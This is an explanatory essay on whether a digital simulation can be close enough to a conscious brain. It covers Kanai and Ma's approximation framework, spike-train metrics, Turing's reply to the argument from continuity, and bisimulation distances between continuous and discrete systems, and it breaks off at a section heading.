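# Judging whether a digital simulation preserves the continuous variables of a conscious system

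## What does it mean for a digital simulation to be close to a conscious brain?

A digital brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, how the state of all or part of a brain changes. Neuroscientists use such programs to study single nerve cells and networks. Philosophers and consciousness researchers also ask whether a running program that simulated the whole brain of a conscious person would itself be conscious. Part of the dispute is about accuracy. Many physical quantities in a brain vary smoothly, including voltages across cell membranes, chemical concentrations and electric field strengths. A digital computer works with discrete numbers and can only approximate these quantities, so anyone who expects the simulation to be conscious has to hold that the approximation is close enough.

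To say how close a digital simulation is to a conscious brain, one must specify which quantities count and how much a difference in each matters. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that being a simulation does not by itself show that a system lacks consciousness. They accept that no simulation will match a brain exactly, since brains are noisy, continuous and partly random, and no two physical systems agree in every microscopic detail. They therefore compare the two systems by a distance, which they say must include the relevant continuous variables if consciousness depends on precise continuous dynamics. This condition is hard to apply because nobody knows which variables those are, and a distance that omits one of them can be zero even when the systems differ in that variable.

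### One voltage and the numbers that replace it

The membrane voltage of a neuron (a nerve cell) is the difference in electric potential between the inside of the cell and its surroundings. At rest it is about −65 millivolts (mV), according to the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues. One incoming excitatory signal raises the voltage by roughly 1 mV before it falls back. If 20 to 50 such signals arrive within a short time, the voltage reaches a threshold 20 to 30 mV above rest and the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels to other cells.

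The voltage is a continuous variable, which means it can take any value in its range. As it rises from −65 to −64 mV, it passes through every value in between, including −64.51 and −64.5. A discrete variable can take only separate values. The number of spikes in a given second is discrete because a neuron can fire four or five times, but not 4.3 times.

A digital computer makes the voltage discrete in two respects. The first is time. The program holds a value for the voltage at 0 ms, another at 0.1 ms, another at 0.2 ms, and works out each from the one before. In a simple and common model the voltage leaks back towards rest at a speed proportional to its distance from rest, and the program applies the rule

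new voltage = old voltage − (time step ÷ time constant) × (old voltage − resting voltage).

With a time constant of 10 ms and a step of 0.1 ms, each step removes one hundredth of the voltage's remaining distance to −65 mV. A voltage starting at −55 mV moves to −55.1 mV after one step and −55.199 mV after two. The smooth curve that the program approximates is at −55.198 mV by then, so the program is off by about a thousandth of a millivolt. A shorter step reduces the error but makes the calculation take longer.

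The second respect is the value itself, which a computer stores with a limited number of binary digits, or bits. If a program uses 16 bits to cover a range of 200 mV, it can represent 65,536 levels, about 0.003 mV apart. In the 64-bit format that most scientific programs use, the gaps near −65 mV are about a hundred-trillionth of a millivolt. Using more bits narrows the gaps but doesn't eliminate them, and in a chaotic system even a tiny rounding error can grow.

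Whether a computer or a brain counts as discrete or continuous depends on how finely it is described. Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another, since "everything really moves continuously." A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, though for most purposes we can ignore them. *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* (Eliasmith, 2000) makes this idea more precise with two definitions. A system is discrete in time, relative to a chosen time step, if its state stays constant throughout each step. It is discrete in state, relative to a chosen state step, if its value is always a whole multiple of that step. Both definitions allow a little slack, since real systems need some time to change state. A neuron fits them well when described only as "spike" or "no spike" in each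 millisecond, but not when described microvolt by microvolt.

This level of detail, in space and time as well as in value, is usually called grain. Eliasmith concludes that the brain is discrete at a time step of about one millisecond, because noise in the nervous system makes finer differences in spike timing useless as a code. But he was asking what explains cognition, and he assumed that information must pass through spike trains to affect it. Someone who thinks consciousness might depend on a voltage or a field other than through spikes has no reason from this argument to adopt his grain.

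### Measuring the distance

To judge how close a simulation is to a brain, a researcher first chooses which variables to compare, called readouts. A readout could be the voltage at one point on one cell, the spike times of a thousand cells, or the words a person speaks. She then needs an approximation metric, a rule that turns the differences into a single number. Finally, she needs a tolerance, the largest value of that number at which the simulation still counts as close enough.

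*Metric-space analysis of spike trains*, by Victor and Purpura, lists the conditions a distance must meet to be a metric. The distance from a thing to itself is zero, and the distance between two different things is greater than zero. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that two different things can be at distance zero. For example, difference in height is a pseudometric on people, because two different people can be the same height. Any distance that a scientist could actually compute between a brain and a simulation will also be a pseudometric, because nobody can record everything about a brain.

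Victor and Purpura devised their distances for spike trains, the sequences of times at which a neuron fires. In the basic version, the distance between two trains is the lowest total score for the changes that turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike scores 1, and moving a spike scores *q* times the length of the move, where the researcher sets *q*. If moving a spike would score more than 2, deleting it and adding a new one gives a lower total.

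Suppose that a real neuron fires at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 ms. Simulation A fires five times as well, but each spike comes 5 ms late. Simulation B gets the first four spikes exactly right and misses the last. The distances from the real neuron are then:

| | *q* = 0 (moves are free) | *q* = 100 per second | *q* = 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A: right number of spikes, wrong times | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
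| Simulation B: right times, one spike missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When there is no penalty for moving spikes, only their number counts. Simulation A has the right average firing rate, so its distance is zero even though none of its spikes is at the right time. At a penalty of 100 per second, each 5 ms move adds 0.5 to the distance, and A is now farther away than B. At 1,000 per second, a move would add 5, so every late spike counts as a different spike, and A is ten times as far away as B. Only the penalty changes between the columns; the simulations stay the same. *Time-resolved and time-scale adaptive measures of spike train synchrony* (2010) likewise describes raising the penalty as a change from a rate distance to a timing distance.

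Victor and Purpura also define a distance that compares the intervals between spikes. In the version that ignores the stretches before the first spike and after the last, Simulation A is at distance zero for every *q*, because its spikes are 20 ms apart like the real ones. Each of these distances expresses a hypothesis about what matters in a spike train. Absolute times matter if the next cell responds to spikes that coincide, and intervals matter if its response depends on how long ago the last spike came. Victor and Purpura could test such hypotheses because they knew which sight or sound they had presented, so they could check which distance, at which *q*, best grouped a neuron's responses to the same one. A researcher who wants a distance suited to consciousness has no such independent record of what a simulation experiences, if it experiences anything.

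None of the numbers in the table depends on the membrane voltage between spikes, so they would be the same for a program that contained no voltages and only produced spikes at scheduled times. Gerstner and colleagues point out that the spikes of a given neuron all look alike, so their shape carries no information and only their number and timing matter. This is a good reason to use spike times as the readout when the question is what one neuron transmits to another. Whether it is also a good reason when the question is about experience depends on what one thinks experience requires.

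### What the simulation would have to preserve

Theories of consciousness disagree about what a simulation must preserve to be close to a conscious brain. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, so a simulation would have to preserve those causal relations. Computational functionalism adds that these causal roles are computational, so any physical system that carries out the right computation will do. The simulation would have to go through the right states in the right order, both for the inputs it received and for any others it might have received. On this view, the exact voltage of a neuron matters only as far as the computation depends on it.

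Substrate-dependent views hold that the physical make-up of the system also matters. Kanai and Ma discuss two of them. According to biological naturalism, consciousness may require causal powers of living tissue, such as those of membranes, neurotransmitters or metabolism, in which case a simulation without these powers would fail. According to integrated information theory, a simulation must preserve the cause-effect structure of the physical system itself, which a computer may lack even if it reproduces every input and output of a brain.

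All of these views need to distinguish constitutive variables, which are part of what consciousness consists in, from variables that are connected with consciousness in some other way. For example, when a pot of water is heated on a stove, the flame causes the water to be hot, the pot is a precondition because it holds the water, and the reading on a thermometer is an effect. The motion of the molecules is constitutive, because the water's being hot consists in that motion.

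Light that falls on the eye causes a visual experience, a supply of oxygen is a precondition of it, and the sentence "I see red" is an effect of it. If oxygen only keeps neurons working, a simulation can do without it, provided that something else keeps the simulation working. If the membrane voltage matters only as a cause of spikes, something else may cause them instead. A simulation cannot leave out a constitutive variable in this way, so these are the variables that an approximation metric has to include. It is an open question whether the membrane voltage is a cause, a precondition, an effect or a constituent of experience. Experiments have trouble answering it, because changing a variable may make experience vanish whether that variable is a constituent or only a cause or precondition.

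### Turing's reply to the argument from continuity

In the same 1950 article, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions a person and a machine, sees only their typed answers, and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered several objections, including an early form of the worry about continuous variables, which he called the argument from continuity in the nervous system. According to this objection, the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. We therefore cannot expect a discrete machine to mimic the nervous system's behaviour.

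Turing accepted that a discrete machine must be different from a continuous one, and later in the article he repeated that a wholly mechanical mind would still not be a discrete-state machine. But he denied that the interrogator could take advantage of the difference.

His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine of his day that represented quantities by continuous physical motions, typically the turning of shafts, and that in some models typed out its results. Its answers were slightly inexact, and a digital computer could not predict exactly which answer it would give to a problem. The computer could nevertheless give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, which is about 3.1416, it might choose at random among five values:

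| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The probabilities add up to 1 and the average answer is 3.1406, very near the true value. Turing made the figures up as an illustration. A computer that typed 3.1416 every time would be recognisable because it was too accurate, but Turing thought that one whose errors were about as frequent and as large as the analyser's would be very difficult to tell from it. An interrogator might still notice a difference over many questions, for instance if a worn part made all of the analyser's answers on one afternoon a little too high, but a better program could copy that as well.

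This answers the objection Turing had stated, which was about mimicking behaviour, because behaviour of the right sort does not require the right value on each occasion. In terms of distance, Turing's readout is the typed answer, and his tolerance is whatever difference an interrogator fails to notice. The angles of the shafts are not among the readouts. A program that calculated the position of every shaft from moment to moment, and typed its answers accordingly, might do no better in the game than the little table above with a random-number generator attached. Success in the game therefore implies nothing about the continuous variables inside the analyser or a brain. Turing did not claim that it did. He granted that there is some mystery about consciousness and thought that his own question could be answered without clearing it up.

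The two programs differ when someone inspects or interferes with their internal parts. If one shaft of the analyser is held still, the analyser's later answers change. The first program has a number that corresponds to the shaft, and fixing that number changes the later answers in a similar way, whereas the second program has nothing equivalent to fix. A forced change of this kind is an intervention, and Kanai and Ma require a comparison between brain and simulation to cover internal interventions and internal readouts as well as outward behaviour. They illustrate this by comparing a small system that has two internal variables with a table that stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. The table matches the system's behaviour perfectly, but it need not contain any part that responds as either variable would.

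## How does closeness in organisation become a claim about closeness in experience?

Kanai and Ma use two assumptions to connect a small distance between a brain and a simulation to experience, because the distance alone implies nothing about it. The first is that consciousness depends on causal organisation, the pattern of how a system's states change and respond under inputs and interventions. The second is that a small change in this organisation makes only a small change in experience. Most of their framework is an attempt to define causal organisation precisely.

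Ma and Kanai (2026) call their general position intrinsic computational functionalism. On this view, if consciousness is computational, the computation has to belong to the physical system itself and not to somebody's interpretation of it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation depends on an observer. Their example is a logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. An engineer who reads 5 volts as "true" will say that the gate computes AND. One who reads 0 volts as "true" will say that it computes OR, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. Ma and Kanai, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer arguments of this type by separating the labels from what the circuit does. Under either reading, raising both inputs to 5 volts raises the output.

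### Why outputs are not enough

An earlier definition of causal organisation, which Kanai and Ma proposed in *Canonical Functionalism* (2026), covers only inputs and outputs. It identifies a state by the outputs the system would give after every possible series of further inputs. Their example is a device that receives a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd. It has four internal states, one pair in which it reports "even" and another in which it reports "odd". A 0 switches it between the two states of a pair, and a 1 sends it to the other pair. No series of inputs can reveal which member of a pair the device is in, so the four states reduce to two. Kanai and Ma prove that any two deterministic systems that give the same outputs for every series of inputs reduce to the same structure, apart from the names of the states.

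The proof applies equally to a mechanism and to a lookup table of its outputs. Kanai and Ma concluded that anyone who thinks this structure settles whether a system is conscious has to accept that the table is conscious too, and that rejecting the table requires naming a further property it lacks. They did not conclude that the table would be conscious, and in the later paper they name the organisation of the internal parts as such a property. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly distinguishes shallow functions, which are just behaviour, from the deeper functions inside a system that produce it.

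In the later paper, the description of a physical system includes its possible states, inputs, interventions and readouts, and a rule for how its state changes over time. The role of a state consists of the values that every readout would take from then on, under every intervention and every series of further inputs. For example, the role of a neuron's state at −60 mV includes how the voltage would change if an experimenter injected a current or silenced a neighbouring cell.

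The two-variable system that Kanai and Ma compare with a lookup table shows what difference this makes. Its variables *x* and *y* and its input are each 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The output is *x*. Here is a short run of the system, followed by the same run with an intervention that forces *y* to 0 at time 1:

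| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| *x*, *y* without intervention | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *x*, *y* with *y* forced to 0 at time 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine with one register (a small unit of memory) for *x* and another for *y* can match both runs. If an engineer sets the *y* register to 0 at time 1, the output at time 2 changes from 1 to 0, as it does in the original system.

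A lookup table matches the run without the intervention, but it may have no part that corresponds to *y*. Labelling certain addresses in the table as *y* = 1 would not make changing them have the effects of changing *y*, unless the table already worked that way. A device that plays back the recorded outputs 0, 0, 1, 0 does even worse, since it gives these outputs whatever the input.

An unfolded circuit is a harder case. It has a separate component for each variable at each time (*x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on), with signals that run only forwards. It gives the right outputs for every series of inputs up to a fixed length, and forcing *y*₁ to 0 has the right effect on what follows. But holding *y* at 0 for a whole run takes one change in the machine with registers and coordinated changes to every *y* component in the circuit. Kanai and Ma infer that the interventions on the two systems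 cannot be paired one-to-one in a way that preserves their effects, so the systems have different causal organisations.

This verdict depends on what counts as one intervention. Someone who counted the coordinated change as one intervention could pair it with the single change in the other machine. Kanai and Ma do not count it that way because no single component of the circuit plays the role of *y* throughout. They leave open whether having such a component matters for consciousness.

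### Which distinctions belong to the system

A register that holds a 1 does not stay at exactly the same voltage. To treat it as having two states, an engineer has to sort its possible voltages into bins and count all the voltages in one bin as the same. Such a sorting is a partition. Kanai and Ma call a partition intrinsic, meaning that its distinctions are the system's own, if it meets five conditions:

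1. Physical causes inside the system produce the moves from bin to bin.
2. Interventions change these moves, and the readouts, in a systematic way.
3. Renaming the variables leaves the structure as it was.
4. Each bin owes its identity to its causal role, whatever meaning anyone gives it.
5. The current bin, the intervention and the further inputs together determine the next bin. This is called dynamical closure.

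These conditions exclude far-fetched interpretations of ordinary objects. A clever enough code can pair a rock's successive states with the steps of any calculation. But heating the rock will not change its later states in the way that changing a variable changes the calculation's later steps.

Choosing a partition still takes theory. Ma and Kanai mention that a neural system can be described by its membrane potentials or by its firing rates, and this choice determines whether a continuous voltage enters the comparison at all. They argue that a partition can be wrong in a way that a label cannot. If a researcher uses her partition to predict the effect of an intervention and the prediction fails, she has a reason to change the partition. This tests whether she has the causes right, but not whether she has found the variables on which experience depends, since two partitions at different grains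 may both predict their own effects correctly. Ma and Kanai leave the choice of grain open.

Under the exact version of the definition, one system realizes the causal organisation of another if both have intrinsic partitions and their states, inputs, interventions and readouts pair off one to one in a way that respects the dynamics. If an intervention takes the brain from state *s* to state *t*, the paired intervention must take the machine from the state paired with *s* to the state paired with *t*, and the readouts must agree over time. The machine has to go through these states physically, so a file that lists the brain's connections does not qualify. If the relevant organisation includes parts of the body or the environment, the machine needs counterparts of those too. It does not need to contain the same materials. Reproducing the relevant physical make-up as well would be duplication,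 which Kanai and Ma consider unnecessary.

### From a match in organisation to a bound on experience

The exact theorem is about a property of experience, such as whether a system is conscious or what its experience is like. It assumes that causal organisation alone determines this property, so that two systems with the same organisation always share it. Under this assumption, a machine that realizes the organisation of a brain shares the property with that brain.

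Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions and that the proof "carries no hidden work". They say the substance lies in the definition of realization and the assumption that organisation determines experience. They claim to have given "the same organisation" a precise meaning, and they do not offer the theorem as evidence that any simulation is conscious. The theorem also does not explain why organisation should come with experience at all.

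Since exact realization is too strict for noisy brains, they add an approximate version. It needs two distances, one between the causal organisations of two systems and one between their experiences. The stability assumption is that there is a constant *L*, greater than zero, such that for any two systems in the relevant class

distance between experiences ≤ *L* × distance between organisations.

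The theorem states that if the distance between the organisations is less than some number ε, the distance between the experiences is less than *L* × ε. The entire proof is "Immediate from the stability assumption."

For example, suppose that *L* is 3 and that a simulation lies within 0.02 of a brain. Their experiences then differ by less than 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. To guarantee a difference of less than 0.03, the simulation would need to lie within 0.01 of the brain.

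Nobody can yet replace these figures with measured ones. Kanai and Ma list possible components of the distance between organisations, such as differences in responses to interventions, in information flow and in the patterns into which the dynamics settle, but they do not choose among them or weight them. There is no agreed scale for the distance between experiences, least of all between a person and a machine that may have no experience. Without one, nobody knows whether 0.06 would be a slight change in a shade of red or the loss of all colour.

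The constant *L* is unknown for the same reasons, and its value also depends on the units. If a researcher multiplied every distance between organisations by ten, ε would become 0.2, *L* would become 0.3, and the bound would still be 0.06. Calling an *L* of 3 small is therefore meaningless until the scales for organisation and experience are both fixed. Even then, measuring a few pairs of systems would not establish *L*, because the inequality has to hold for every pair in the class.

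### Why an omitted variable breaks the bound

The stability assumption can fail when the approximation metric is a pseudometric. Two systems that differ only in a voltage that the metric ignores are at distance zero. Since *L* × 0 = 0 for any *L*, the assumption implies that the two systems have identical experiences. If the voltage affects experience, no value of *L* makes the assumption true for this metric, and the theorem does not apply.

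This gives a reason for Kanai and Ma's rule that the metric must include any continuous variables on which consciousness depends. They treat electromagnetic fields, energy flow and quantum effects in the same way. Each may be part of the organisation a simulation has to preserve, but none automatically rules out simulated consciousness. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma had already proposed that a theorist should build features such as timescale, metabolism or randomness into the structure she compares if they are relevant to consciousness.

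The metric must include a variable, but that may not be enough, because the weight it gives the variable also matters. Suppose a difference of 1 mV adds only 0.001 to the distance between organisations but changes experience by 0.3. *L* must then be at least 300. For a simulation within 0.02 of the brain, the theorem would guarantee only that the experiences differ by less than 6. If the scale for experience runs from 0 to 1, that is true of any two experiences. And if experience changed abruptly at some exact voltage, a metric that treated nearby voltages as close would have no finite *L*.

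### What happens when the states form a continuum

Kanai and Ma's constructions cover only deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps. They say they have not established extensions to continuous time or random dynamics. A researcher who follows their rule and puts continuous voltages into the metric therefore goes beyond what they have proved. The final multiplication by *L* would still be valid, but she would first need a definition of causal organisation that applies to a continuous system and lets her compare it with a finite one.

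Exact realization is impossible if every voltage counts as a separate state. There are infinitely many voltages between −65 and −64 mV, but a memory of *n* bits has only 2ⁿ states, so the two can't be paired one-to-one. A digital computer could match the brain exactly only if the brain's states fell into finitely many bins that met the five conditions.

Rounding does not generally produce such bins. In the earlier example of the neuron with the leaking voltage, if *x* is the neuron's distance from rest in millivolts and the time step is 1 ms, each step turns *x* into 0.9*x*. If we sort the values by whole millivolts, one bin runs from 0 up to 1, the next from 1 up to 2, and so on. The values 1.05 and 1.9 start in the same bin, but one step later they are 0.945 and 1.71, which are in different bins. The current bin therefore does not determine the next one, and dynamical closure fails.

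Narrower bins do not solve the problem. With equal bins of any width, eight in ten contain values that end up in different bins after one step. The neuron's next state therefore looks partly random to someone who knows only its current bin. For example, if all values from 1 to 2 are equally likely, one in nine drops into the lowest bin and the others stay where they are. Rounding makes a deterministic system look random, and the proofs do not cover such systems.

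The bins can instead follow the dynamics, with boundaries at 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, each nine tenths of the one before, and a single last bin for everything below some small value. Values that share a bin before the leak then share one after it, so this finite partition is closed as long as the neuron receives no input. But if an incoming signal adds 1 mV just before the leak, the values 7.5 and 8.05, which start in the same bin, move to 7.65 and 8.145, on opposite sides of the boundary at 8.1. Closure has to hold for every admissible input, so this partition fails too.

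None of this rules out a closed partition at some coarser grain. Ma and Kanai point out that brains also have discrete events, such as all-or-nothing spikes and the release of neurotransmitter in fixed packets, so discreteness alone cannot disqualify a computer without disqualifying brains too. This is a fair reply to an objection to discreteness as such, but not to the view that experience depends on the voltages between spikes, because on that view a description in terms of spikes and packets leaves out a constitutive variable. If that view is right, a digital simulation can realize the brain's organisation only approximately, and whether it comes close enough depends on how one measures the distance between a continuous system and a finite one.

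### Is the rule about continuous variables circular?

One could object that the rule is circular, because a researcher must already know what consciousness depends on to choose which variables to include in the metric, and that is the question in dispute. Also, if a simulation came very close to a brain by some metric and still lacked experience, a defender of the framework could always say that the metric had left something out, so no case could count against the framework.

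Bishop and Nasuto raise a related objection. They grant that voltages act on other voltages whether or not anyone interprets them. But they argue that "the right organisation" describes a class of systems, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. In their view, this brings back the observer whom Kanai and Ma wanted to remove. They also report Ganesh's argument that the case for computational functionalism is circular. Ganesh argues that nobody has independently observed that a non-biological system is conscious, so people who count such systems as evidence have already assumed that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness.

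Kanai and Ma's rule is only a conditional. It would be circular to use it to prove that some simulation is conscious, but they don't do this. The rule resembles an instruction to test drinking water for every substance that makes people ill. That instruction isn't circular, though it is of little use to someone who doesn't know which substances these are. It also implies that a good result for lead is no evidence about arsenic. Likewise, a close match in spike times is no evidence about a variable that spike times don't reflect.

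The rule also requires both sides to be specific. Someone who claims that a simulation preserves experience has to say which variables her metric includes, at what grain and with what weights, and why the variables she leaves out do not matter. Someone who denies it because the brain is continuous has to name the continuous variable that the simulation fails to preserve and explain why experience depends on it. Once the simulation's defender commits to a metric, she can turn out to be wrong, and she cannot add a variable later without giving up her original claim.

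Ma and Kanai describe their criteria in this even-handed way, as a burden that "either side must shoulder". In the paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma put more of the burden on the critic, who must identify a missing structure and explain why consciousness requires it. The even-handed version fits their theorem better, because a defender of the simulation who applies the theorem must support the claims that the distance is small in some metric and that the stability assumption holds for that metric.

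Bishop and Nasuto also object that two systems can have the same causal profile but different physical constitutions. Specifying the variables does not answer this objection. They believe that consciousness requires a living system that produces and maintains itself through its metabolism. Adding metabolic variables to the metric would not satisfy them if a computer could match those variables without having a metabolism. Kanai and Ma allow that if biological features are constitutive of consciousness, a simulation that lacks them fails. But if a simulation has to reproduce the physical constitution itself, realizing a conscious system means duplicating it. Bishop and Nasuto reject the assumption that organisation alone determines experience, and no approximation metric can settle whether they are right.

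## How can the distance between a continuous system and a digital one be measured?

Kanai and Ma need a number for the distance between two causal organisations, but they leave open how to calculate it. Engineers who check the software in cars, aircraft or factories have a similar problem, because the software is discrete and the physical process it controls is continuous. They have developed distances between the two kinds of system. Neuroscientists have others for comparing spike trains, and researchers who study causal models have some that take interventions into account. Any of these could supply part of what Kanai and Ma need. These distances compare different readouts, at different moments and under different interventions, so two systems can be close by one distance and far apart by another.

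### Matching the moves of two systems

*Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) describes every system, discrete or continuous, as a transition system. A transition system has a set of possible states, some of which are initial states, and a set of labelled transitions from one state to another. In a continuous system the label is a length of time, so the transition labelled "0.1 ms" leads from the present state to the state 0.1 ms later. Labels can also stand for inputs or interventions. An observation map gives the values of the readouts for each state. For example, the state of a neuron may include its voltage and the concentrations of several ions, while the observation map gives only the voltage.

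To compare a brain with a program, a researcher looks for a way to pair states of the brain with states of the program. The pairing is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if every pair (*b*, *p*) meets three conditions:

1. The readouts of *b* and *p* differ by at most ε.
2. If the brain can move from *b* to *b*′, the program can move from *p*, under the same label, to a partner of *b*′.
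3. If the program can move from *p* to *p*′, the brain can move from *b*, under the same label, to a partner of *p*′.

Every initial state of either system must also have a partner among the initial states of the other. The bisimulation distance is, roughly, the smallest ε for which such a pairing exists. Conditions 2 and 3 rule out pairing states whose readouts agree now but diverge later, because the states that follow must also be partners at every later step.

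A pairing that meets conditions 1 and 2 but not 3 is only an approximate simulation. In this technical sense, the program simulates the brain if it can match each of the brain's moves, even if nobody wrote it as a model of the brain and it can also do things the brain can't.

Girard and Pappas define a hierarchy of distances. The table lists the first three in one direction, from the brain to the program. Each is at least as large as the one above it.

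| Distance | What it measures | A difference that leaves it at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | How far the readout values that the brain can reach are from the nearest values that the program can reach | The brain's voltage repeats −65, −60, −55 mV and the program's repeats −65, −55, −60 mV |
| Trajectory | How far each possible course of the brain's readouts is, at the worst moment, from the nearest course that the program can produce | An outcome is still open in the brain but already settled in the program |
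| Simulation | How closely the program can match the brain move by move | The program can also reach −40 mV, and the brain cannot |
| Bisimulation | How closely each system can match the other move by move | The brain has an extra variable that never affects the readouts |

As an example of the second row, suppose that a neuron goes from −65 to −60 mV, and then either to −70 or to −50 mV. The brain has one state at −60 mV, which can lead to either voltage. The program has two states at −60 mV, one that leads only to −70 and one that leads only to −50. Both systems can produce the same two sequences of voltages, so the trajectory distance is zero. But the brain's state at −60 mV must be matched with one of the program's two, and in either case the brain can move to a voltage 20 mV away from the only one the program can reach next. The bisimulation distance is therefore 20 mV. In a deterministic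 system, each state has only one possible move under each label, so the trajectory and bisimulation distances are equal.

The reachability distance ignores timing. The other three require the labels to match exactly, so they heavily penalize a program that is slightly late. If the program produces the right spike 3 ms late, the voltages differ by about 100 mV while the real neuron is firing, as much as if the program had missed the spike. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) uses one tolerance for values and another for time. A wait in one system can match a wait in the other that is longer or shorter by up to *h*. With an *h* of 3 ms, the late spike is within the tolerance. However, the tolerance applies separately to each wait. If every interval between spikes is 0.5 ms too long, the systems can match with an *h* of 0.5 ms, even though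 the program is 50 ms behind after 100 spikes.

### Bounding the error without running the systems

Nobody could calculate a bisimulation distance by trying out every pairing of the states of two continuous systems. Girard and Pappas show that a suitable function can give an upper limit instead. A bisimulation function *V* assigns a number to each pair of states and has two properties:

- *V*(*b*, *p*) is at least as large as the difference between the readouts of *b* and *p*.
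- For every move of either system, the other has a move under the same label after which *V* is no larger than before.

If *V* starts at 0.3 mV, the other system can always move so that *V* never exceeds 0.3 mV. The readouts then never differ by more than 0.3 mV, however long the systems run. The function serves as a certificate because anyone can check the two properties without running either system. Such functions resemble the Lyapunov functions of control theory, so engineers know how to look for them. A Lyapunov function never increases as a system runs, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction.

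In a test case, Girard and Pappas checked whether the readouts of a deterministic system with 100 dimensions could ever enter an unsafe region. They replaced the system with versions of six and ten dimensions and calculated an error limit for each. The limit for the six-dimensional version was too large to rule out danger. The ten-dimensional version was close enough to show that the original was safe, and the calculation took about 4 seconds, compared with 51 for the original. Ninety of the original dimensions had no counterpart in this version. That is an advantage in a safety check, where only the readouts matter. But if one of the ninety were a constitutive variable of consciousness, the proof of safety would still be valid even though the smaller system lacked that variable.

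A certificate based on a particular *V* may also give a limit far above the true distance, so a large limit does not show that two systems are far apart.

Girard and Pappas also prove that if each part of a system has a good approximation, as measured by their trajectory, simulation or bisimulation distance, the approximations together approximate the whole. This does not justify checking a brain one neuron at a time, because the theorem applies only when the parts interact solely by making transitions with the same label at the same time. Neurons also change each other's voltages by amounts that depend on their own states, so an error in one can become an error in the input of the next.

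### Rounding a leaky membrane

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) prove in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* that incrementally stable continuous systems have a close discrete counterpart. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories approach each other when they receive the same input, wherever they start. If they start a distance *r* apart, they are at most β(*r*, *t*) apart after time *t*, where β shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

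The discrete model rounds each variable to a grid with spacing η and moves in time steps of length τ. It may also replace the real inputs with a limited selection, which puts the state wrong by at most μ per step. The theorem states that the model has precision ε if

β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε.

The left side adds up what remains of an error of size ε after one step and the new errors from the inputs and rounding. If the total is at most ε, an error that starts within ε stays within ε forever. For any ε, however small, some choice of step, grid and inputs meets the condition. If the variables stay in a bounded range, the discrete model is also finite.

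A leaky membrane with a time constant of 20 ms is incrementally stable. The gap between two voltages shrinks by the factor *e*^(−*t*/20) in *t* milliseconds, because both leak towards the same value. Suppose that a program calculates the exact decay over steps of 0.1 ms, gets the inputs right, and rounds the voltage to the nearest 0.001 mV after each step. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.0005 mV per step, and the leak removes about 0.5% of the existing error. The condition becomes

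ε ≥ 0.0005 ÷ (1 − *e*^(−0.005)) ≈ 0.1 mV.

The bound is a hundred times the grid spacing because errors from many steps accumulate before the leak removes them.

If the program uses a step of 0.05 ms with the same rounding, the leak removes only about 0.25% of the error per step, and the bound doubles to 0.2 mV. A shorter step reduces the error of an approximate rule for the decay, but the program then rounds more often. Keeping the bound at 0.1 mV requires halving the grid spacing too. Rounding error hardly matters with 64-bit numbers, because the bound for a 0.1 ms step is then about a trillionth of a millivolt.

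The error of 0.1 mV can occur. A voltage 0.1 mV above rest should fall by slightly less than 0.0005 mV in one step of 0.1 ms, but the program rounds the result back up to the starting value. Any higher simulated voltage therefore falls to 0.1 mV above rest and stays there, while the real membrane's voltage keeps falling towards rest until the two differ by almost exactly 0.1 mV. With the shorter step, the simulated voltage stops 0.2 mV above rest.

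The theorem compares the two systems only at the end of each step, so a voltage that oscillated exactly once in every 0.1 ms step would look constant. This limitation matters more when the steps are long. For a damped pendulum whose angle and speed both stay between −1 and 1, Pola and colleagues obtain a precision of 0.25 with only 25 discrete states, but they compare the systems once every two seconds.

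The membrane in this example never fires. If two neurons have the same firing threshold and their voltages differ by 0.001 mV, one can be above the threshold and the other below it, and a millisecond later one may be at the peak of a spike while the other is not. Nearby states then move apart, and the theorem no longer applies.

Pola and colleagues use a simple unstable system to show why they assume stability. Its single variable grows at a rate equal to its own value, so the gap between any two trajectories grows exponentially. Suppose a discrete model has states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even without end. There are more real numbers than such a list can hold, so two different starting values must share a discrete state. The gap between them eventually exceeds 2ε, and no single readout of the model can then be within ε of both. This system therefore has no such discrete model,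 whatever the precision ε. Nearby trajectories also separate in a chaotic system, so it is not incrementally stable, but they usually stay within a bounded range. A similar argument therefore rules out only models whose precision is fine compared with that range.

### A field that the readouts leave out

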